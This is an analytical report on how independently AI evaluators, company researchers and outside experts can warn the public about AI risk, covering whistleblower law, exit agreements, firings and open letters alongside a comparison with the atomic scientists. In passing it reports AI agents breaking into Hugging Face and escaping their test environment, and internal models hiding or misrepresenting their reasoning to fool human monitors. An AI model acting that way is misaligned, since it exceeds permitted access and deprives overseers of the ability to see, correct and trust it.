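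The case for independence is weaker when the evaluator is also a business partner. In its October announcement, Anthropic accepted that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. A month earlier, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust the technology. However, its size could help with the shortage of evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation and no settled way to fund it.

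One remedy is to publish more of the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders should be able to form their own views instead of relying on an evaluator's verdict. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Published evidence would make it easier to spot evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the company. It would also bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from faster progress. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" safety is premature because most of the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

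METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Its November assessment of Anthropic fell well short because of the redactions. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since publishing details that help competitors speed up might increase the danger. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of which details to withhold.

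### Legal protection and the right to test

Researchers who test a model without the company's invitation have little legal protection. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but many safety tests involve doing so. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks these terms, and might sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers asked AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety research. This promise, known as a safe harbour, would let people test a model without first asking its developer. Some companies already made similar promises to people looking for ordinary security flaws, but these did not reliably cover tests of a model's behaviour.

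American copyright law creates another uncertainty because it restricts bypassing digital locks. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, because it thought the problems researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

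Governments could give outsiders access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. From August 2026, a company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

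METR already advises the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, under a contract that provides a small part of its income. If the Commission appointed METR's staff to examine a model, the developer would have to give them access even if it disliked their last report.

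## What company researchers can say in public

Company researchers use unreleased models every day, so they will often notice a danger before any outside evaluator does. They can usually say in public that advanced AI is dangerous, and many have. Publicly describing a fault in a particular model is much harder, because almost everything they know about it is confidential.

### What an employee risks

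AI companies require their staff to keep company information secret. They have good reasons, since rivals would like to copy their model designs and a detailed account of a weakness could help someone exploit it. But the same rule covers evidence that a model is dangerous. An employee who follows it can warn only in general terms, which are easy to dismiss.

Some employees also sign non-disparagement terms, in which they promise not to criticise the company. These restrict more than confidentiality terms do because they cover opinions, including opinions about facts that are already public.

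Pay adds to the pressure on researchers to stay quiet. Companies usually grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property in stages. If a company grants a researcher $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years and dismisses her after one, she keeps $1 million and loses $3 million, even when the company follows the contract exactly.

A dismissed researcher also loses access to the models and can't check whether the company fixed the problem. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and a reputation for leaking could keep a researcher from getting a job at any of them.

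A company can also limit what its researchers say without threatening anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) there was a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

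### The OpenAI exit agreements

The best-documented case of a company buying silence is the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign until May 2024. According to the news site Vox, quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement banned former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

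Vested shares are pay that an employee has already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay, whereas many severance deals offer extra money for silence. The secrecy clause also harmed the public, who couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, the clause should never have existed and he had not known about it. The clause could have worked as a threat even if OpenAI never used it.

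Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this wasn't everyone, and that anyone still bound couldn't say so. The post offers no evidence that OpenAI deliberately left out its critics, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

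OpenAI stopped penalizing former employees for criticizing it, but the duty of confidentiality remained, and current staff could still lose their unvested shares if they were dismissed. The change also happened because one person was prepared to lose a fortune and a journalist obtained the documents, which can't be relied on to happen again.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

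- No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through an employee's vested financial interests.
- A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- A culture of open criticism in which staff can also raise concerns with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

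The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. To address this objection, the signatories agreed that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily.

Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, all of them current or former OpenAI staff. Four of the five who still worked at one of the companies withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had left. The sample is tiny, but this pattern would be expected if working at a company made people less willing to speak openly.

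### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in.

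The researchers say the stated reasons were pretexts. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any company secrets. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access.

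*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said it had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Any company would want to protect such details, if only to keep out hackers.

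The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed. The effect on their former colleagues is much the same either way. Someone at OpenAI who talks to METR as part of the job now knows that such conversations can get them fired, but not which remarks would. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell approved evaluators, and by giving written reasons when it dismisses someone for breaking them.

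An earlier case was just as hard to judge from outside. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Politicians have supported the researchers more readily than the evidence justifies. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). But the three may not have been whistleblowers in law. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who says that existing law protects Californians who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who go to private organisations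 or the press.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, but building a dangerous AI model is often legal. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident as an example. If an employee had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and had told a government body, it is unclear whether American law would have protected them, because the company might not have broken any rule by running the test.

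The table compares California's law, the main federal proposal and the European Union's rules.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work |
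| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology | Breaches of the AI Act and of EU law in certain other areas |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem | Regulators, Congress and supervisors with authority to act | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies, or in some circumstances the public |

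California's governor approved the state law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in September. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. A safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would be covered, but an engineer who noticed the same danger while fixing something else might not be.

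The risk also has to be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall below that threshold, so an employee who foresaw one might have to show that the company had broken some other part of the act.

The law covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than that, which implies that at least one took more, so its staff are probably covered. But a new company with efficient methods could build a very capable model without reaching the threshold, and its safety researchers would have no rights under this law.

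SB 53 is more useful inside companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must provide an anonymous reporting channel. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) explains that the company must update the person who reported a concern every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. Executives would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had told them. An employee who sues successfully can also recover legal fees, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters.

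Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, and covered staff can report the violation. The federal bill has no equivalent provision. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends that Congress close this gap.

In most other respects the federal bill is broader. Senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and in June 2026 two of them proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. The act would protect a warning about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. LawAI considers this its most important feature. Federal law has used this wording for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues report that courts have not required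 a danger to be catastrophic. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, adds that companies could no longer use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep such disputes out of public view.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, may also protect staff at publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, so the Act might protect an employee there who reported that the company had misled investors about a model's safety. It would not protect one who reported only that the model was dangerous.

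The European Union comes closest to protecting a public warning. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. People who go public keep the directive's protection if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Ignoring such a risk can be illegal in itself, so EU law avoids much of the gap found in American law. However, the leading Western developers employ most of their researchers in the United States, where a European directive is unlikely to stop a dismissal.

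Neither the California law nor the federal bill covers disclosures to an organisation like METR. Bullock thinks such disclosures probably shouldn't be protected, and there is a case for his view, because private groups aren't accountable to the public and anyone could start one. But government offices may have few people who could understand a technical warning about a new model. Lawmakers could approve a short list of expert organisations and bind them to secrecy, which would give employees someone competent to talk to without protecting every leak. This would partly provide the "appropriate independent organization" that the 2024 signatories wanted.

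### Whether the job changes minds

An employer could change what researchers believe as well as what they say in public. A change in belief would be harder to fix, because whistleblower laws don't help someone who no longer sees a problem.

Surveys that divide experts by employer find a difference. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed about 1,000 AI experts in the United States in 2024. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. But Pew's "private companies" include many that don't build advanced models. The question was also about trust in companies, not about how dangerous AI is, and a researcher could trust her employer and still think the technology might cause a disaster.

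The gap also doesn't show that working for a company changed anyone's mind. Suppose half of 100 new graduates distrust AI companies, and 40 of the trusting graduates and 20 of the distrustful ones take company jobs. In a survey the next day, 33% of the company researchers and 75% of the others would express distrust, although nobody had changed their opinion. If ten of the distrustful employees then resigned, the company figure would fall to 20%. A single survey can't separate the effects of who joins and who leaves from any influence of the job.

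Sorting can also work in the opposite direction, because people who worry about AI have often joined companies to make it safer. ABC15 notes that former OpenAI researchers with concerns about how that company was run founded Anthropic. Staff on a company's safety team may well be more frightened of AI than the average professor.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). If he is right, working on AI has not made his colleagues complacent about it. But he is one witness, and someone who resigns over safety has probably spent a lot of time with colleagues who share his fears.

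Working for a company could influence researchers' beliefs in less obvious ways. An employee whose shares are worth millions has a financial reason to accept the argument that a careful company should stay in the race because a careless one would otherwise win. The argument may be correct, but the employee is badly placed to judge it, and might sincerely believe it without noticing the financial interest.

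Researchers could separate these effects by surveying doctoral students before their first job and again a few years later, including those who had since changed employers. If people who joined companies became less worried than similar people who stayed in universities, that would suggest the jobs had changed their views. Having some answer anonymously and others under their own names would also show how much they hold back in public. Without such a survey, the evidence that company jobs restrict speech is much better than the evidence that they change beliefs.

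### What insiders do say

Some company researchers publicly voice concerns about AI development. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, according to NPR. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon when he resigned. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that month that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

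These warnings deserve weight because the people giving them know the systems and have little to gain personally from a slowdown. They are also fairly safe to give. The alignment lead was quoting an essay in which his own chief executive made a similar point. An employee who says that AI is advancing too fast reveals no secrets and may not be disagreeing with the company. It would be riskier to say that a named model deceived its testers last week and that managers ignored it.

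Some warnings have come from people who won't give their names. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced ones have reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

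Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, and they probably didn't all invent the same concerns. But Mills does not say how many of them work at the companies, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or several thousand. Readers also can't tell whether a source saw a test result or heard about it from someone else. People who want a pause may have been more willing to talk than those who think the problems are manageable.

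The companies' replies give the report some support. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the hardest safety work was still to come, and that it might slow down or hold back. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that employees are worried or that the models are hard to control.

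An outside evaluator could check the more specific claims by testing the models. METR may have enough access to do so at Anthropic, but Transluce couldn't publish what it found about OpenAI's internal models.

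## Who has warned the public, compared with the atomic scientists

The atomic scientists are the best-known example of experts who warned the public about a technology they had built, and AI researchers often invoke them. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), compared the race to automate AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. But the atomic scientists had almost no influence while they worked inside the secret bomb project, and their one clear success came after many of them had returned to universities.

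### Warnings from inside the bomb project

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June 1945. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the US government to start work on the bomb. They wanted the government to demonstrate the weapon to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. They argued that an attack without warning would destroy the trust needed for international control, and that a nuclear arms race would begin by the next morning.

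They called themselves a "small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger", but they could tell almost nobody about it. The surviving original was one of only six copies, and showing it to an unauthorised person was a crime under the Espionage Act. Military censors still altered it. They inked out at least one whole sentence, and where the text said the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, they changed the figure to a thousand.

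Franck and colleagues made a good political forecast: they thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They were less accurate about the bomb itself. They expected a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the first test, five weeks after their report, was already that powerful. Insiders can also lack access to important facts. The project kept its sites apart, so the Chicago group probably didn't know how far the bomb designers at Los Alamos had got.

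Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his advisers found the recommendations unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). One adviser was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, so well-informed scientists disagreed with each other as well as with officials.

Szilard then drafted *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at that stage of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard never submitted it, and he softened the demand to win more support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman to rule out the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. About a quarter of the signers were junior scientists or research assistants.

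Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest* that General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had already written to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask how to combat Szilard and his colleagues, while the FBI was following Szilard. Groves held on to the petition until 1 August, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Truman apparently never saw it.

The government later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's petition online, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists alone don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

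### After the scientists went home

Once the bomb was public, the scientists no longer had to convince anyone that it existed. In August 1945 the government released an official account of the project, which explained the basic physics and gave the scientists a rough guide to what they could discuss. Many returned to universities that autumn and took their knowledge of the bomb with them.

The atomic scientists also had the beginnings of an organisation. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest recalls wartime meetings about the political effects of atomic energy in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's site in Tennessee. In November 1945, groups from the different sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. In December, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin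 of the Atomic Scientists*. The public could not read the Franck Report until 1946, when an edited version was published.

The atomic scientists' first big campaign was against the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving military officers to help run atomic energy and imposed long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. Scientists went to Washington to brief members of Congress and journalists. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge, and Truman signed it in August 1946.

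Like the scientists, some of Truman's own officials opposed the first bill. The scientists also had something to gain from defeating it, because military control would have meant more restrictions on their work. They helped to decide who would run the American programme, but they failed completely in their larger aim, international control of atomic weapons, and did not prevent the arms race they had predicted.

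Their independence also had limits. The 1946 Act treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the country was death. Scientists could argue about policy but could not publish the details of a new weapon. Many also depended on government money, because the armed forces and the new commission became the main federal funders of university physics.

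In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a security hearing on Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. His critics used this against him, along with his past links to communists, and the commission revoked his clearance a day before it was due to expire. Oppenheimer kept his academic job in Princeton and could still give lectures, but he lost access to the secrets that had made his advice useful. An AI evaluator who lost a company's cooperation would be in a similar position.

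### Four public statements about AI

AI researchers have mostly warned the public through open letters. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, wanted developers and independent experts to use the time to write safety rules that outsiders would audit. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers at the launch, and the institute's website now gives 31,810.

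Nobody seems to have counted all the signers' employers. In an early copy of the list, in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), six of the 12 people in seventh to eighteenth place worked for companies (three of them AI developers), four for universities or academic institutes, and two for other organisations. One of those two was Rachel Bronson, then president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. This is a very small sample, and the organisers appear to have put prominent people first, so the other signers may have been quite different.

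No leading developer announced a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and they mostly wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, disagreed with almost every line of the letter, and one anonymous signer hadn't read all of it. People who answered the emails may differ from those who didn't, but the study is good evidence that signing an open letter doesn't mean agreeing with its demand.

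The second warning, in May 2023, avoided that problem by asking for very little. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words, called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin* that more than 350 people had signed it.

The center's list labels some signers "AI Scientists" and gives their employers. Of the first 100 with that label, 62 listed only a university or public research institute, 33 listed only a company, four listed both, and one worked for a professional association. Most of the experts near the top of the list were therefore academics, although the chief executives got most of the attention.

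The listed employer does not always show a signatory's current or later work for a company. Scott Aaronson signed as a professor at the University of Texas while on leave at OpenAI. Two of the others, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, signed as Berkeley professors, and by July 2026 they were vice-presidents at Meta and Google. The statement's only test of its own success was whether people discussed the subject, and they did.

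The third statement, from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, made a much stronger demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signers, and the institute's website now gives 134,015.

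Because so many of the signers are members of the public, we would learn little about expert opinion from a breakdown by employer. SiliconANGLE (2025) names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, among the signers. It also describes a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until it was proven safe or banned outright. The companies carried on, and nine months later their own staff wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research.

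The fourth warning, *The MisAnthropic Statement* (18 November 2026), named one company, Anthropic, and called it "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it had described as dangerous, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They asked people to reject what they saw as its attempt to gain power. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, also said that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

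Frank reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) that about 430 people had signed by the next evening. Of the 92 people named on the statement's website, 48 listed a university or research institute, and none listed a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The warning came almost entirely from outside the companies, but mostly not from AI experts. Going by job titles alone, only about seven of the 48 academics work in AI or computer science, while at least ten are mathematicians. This count misses some specialists, such as Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at Harvard's school of government.

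That may not matter much for these charges. Law professors can judge whether a company has weakened a published promise without access to its models. But some of the other signers have commercial interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business benefits from open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin runs a newer AI company. The statement did not stop Anthropic from selling its shares to the public.

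### The staff statement of July 2026

The largest warning from inside the companies is *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signers in July 2026, according to its website, and more than 1,300 by early August. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI down. News reports have sometimes described it as a call for slower development, which is more than the signers asked for. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

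*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made on the first day, with 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the signers, although Google is a far larger company. On this list, 267 signers (24%) were anonymous, compared with six of the 13 who signed the *Right to Warn* letter in 2024.

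Insiders wrote both Szilard's petition and the AI statement, and addressed them to the US government. But Szilard's superiors tried to stop him, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the AI one. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees risked little by signing something their employers supported. The wording might also have been bolder if the companies had not been involved.

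In the press release *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Gottheimer, a member of Congress, backed the statement and called for mandatory rules on AI.

Jacob Coxon signed the staff statement while he was at Anthropic. Six weeks later he resigned, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The difference between the statement and his later remark suggests how much a staff statement can leave out.

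### Hinton, Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

Hinton left Google in May 2023, after working there part-time for about ten years, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He said that Google had behaved responsibly, so he was not exposing wrongdoing. He was 75 and had sold a start-up to Google, so leaving was easier for him than it would be for a young researcher with unvested shares.

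When Bengio signed the pause letter, he was a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, an academic AI institute, as Mila reported in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He has had business interests, including a start-up he co-founded that was sold in 2020, but he never worked for one of the leading developers, so he had no such job to give up. He also signed the statements of May 2023 and October 2025.

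Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, the nearest thing AI has to an official scientific warning system. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Many experts, including many academics, review the published research on what advanced AI can do, the risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but they leave policy recommendations to governments.

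An open letter shows that people are worried, but the report lets readers follow the evidence and see where experts disagree. It also has a chair, a staff and a regular schedule, so its authors can correct their mistakes. But they rely heavily on published research and have no right to inspect a company's unreleased models.

The report can also go out of date quickly. According to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, the second edition, from early 2026, made AI agents a major focus but noted their limits in automating complex tasks. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Shorter updates between editions help, but they can't cover an incident until a company discloses it or someone outside notices it.

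### The two groups compared

The table applies the four conditions for a credible warning to the atomic scientists after the war and to AI experts now.

| | Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | AI experts outside the companies | AI company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Many had built the bomb | Strong on published methods, weaker on the newest models | Strong, though sometimes only about their own project |
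| Access | Little to new weapons work without a clearance | Public and open-weight models; a few invited evaluators see more | Unreleased models and internal records |
| Freedom to speak | Free to discuss policy but not secrets | Mostly free, though some rely on company grants or access | Fairly free to warn in general, but not to describe a particular fault |
| Organisation | A federation and a magazine | Nonprofits, open letters and the International AI Safety Report | Occasional joint statements |

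The biggest difference is that the atomic scientists left the secret project and took their expertise to universities, while AI researchers such as Song and Dragan have been moving from universities to companies. After the war, the government no longer needed most of the scientists it had recruited, but AI companies have no similar reason to let their researchers go.

Knowledge also goes out of date faster in AI. A physicist who left Los Alamos in 1945 could still explain the main danger of atomic weapons several years later. A researcher who left OpenAI in early 2025 has never worked with the company's current models, and may not know how it trains them. Former employees are therefore most useful as witnesses in the first year or so after they leave, when they are also most likely to be in dispute with the company and to hold shares in it.

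The atomic scientists also had an advantage in that they could concentrate on what to do next, because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. People who warn about AI causing extinction have to argue that something unprecedented could happen. The break-in at Hugging Face gave them a real example of AI agents escaping control, but it was minor compared with the disaster they fear.

AI's critics are in some ways better placed than the atomic scientists were. Outsiders can use an advanced AI model for a few dollars, whereas a physicist without clearance could not test a bomb. No law automatically classifies all information about AI, as one did for nuclear weapons. The field is also much larger, and Bengio and his colleagues can advise many governments, while the atomic scientists' main success was in one country.

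### Whether any independent voice is left

The pessimistic argument is that everyone who understands the most advanced AI has a reason to keep quiet, because only the companies can grant access to it, and that everyone who is free to talk is partly guessing. If so, the public can't rely on either group.

This is largely true when the danger lies inside an unreleased model. In November, insiders told Axios that the strongest internal models were hiding their reasoning from monitors, which no professor could have discovered on their own. Even an evaluator who finds such a problem may not be allowed to publish it.

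Many warnings don't require inside access to AI companies. Anyone can compare two versions of a company's safety policy, and researchers can test a public model and show that its safeguards fail. Critics who accuse companies of racing despite their own stated fears also rely largely on public statements. Hinton and Bengio don't need to see Anthropic's latest model to explain why advanced AI may be hard to control, although without seeing it they can't say how close it is to causing a disaster.

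Prominent academics, former employees and nonprofits therefore do warn the public independently about the general risks. The first 100 scientists on the 2023 list included 62 academics, which is evidence that this independent group wasn't tiny. Its independence is less secure than that number suggests, since companies most want to hire the best-known academics.

Nonprofits have financial ties to AI companies too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute still criticised the company in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A financial tie is a reason to examine an organisation's statements more closely, but it doesn't determine what the organisation will do.

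The outside critics are also divided. Some signers of the November statement want AI development to stop, while others want it to go as fast as possible and object mainly to one company gaining too much power. This range of views makes them hard to dismiss as a faction, but it also means they could not easily agree on a law. Although the atomic scientists also disagreed with each other, in 1946 they had one bill to defeat and another to support.

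### Warnings that suit the company

Critics have accused companies of warning about AI to advertise it, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. The warning and the advertisement are sometimes impossible to separate. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code and said AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight. A regulator would read this as a warning, but an investor could read it as a sales pitch.

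The second suspicion is that companies want rules that would hurt their rivals more than themselves. A safety law that cost every developer $10 million would hardly trouble Anthropic, for example, but it could ruin a start-up. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this among the criticisms of the July statement. Another criticism is that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

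The pattern of signatures gives the sceptics some support.

| Statement | What it asked of the companies | Heads of leading developers who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training more powerful models | Elon Musk, whose company xAI was only weeks old |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific | Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
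| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | An end to work on superintelligence until it was safe and had public support | None by the end of that month |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing immediate | Amodei |

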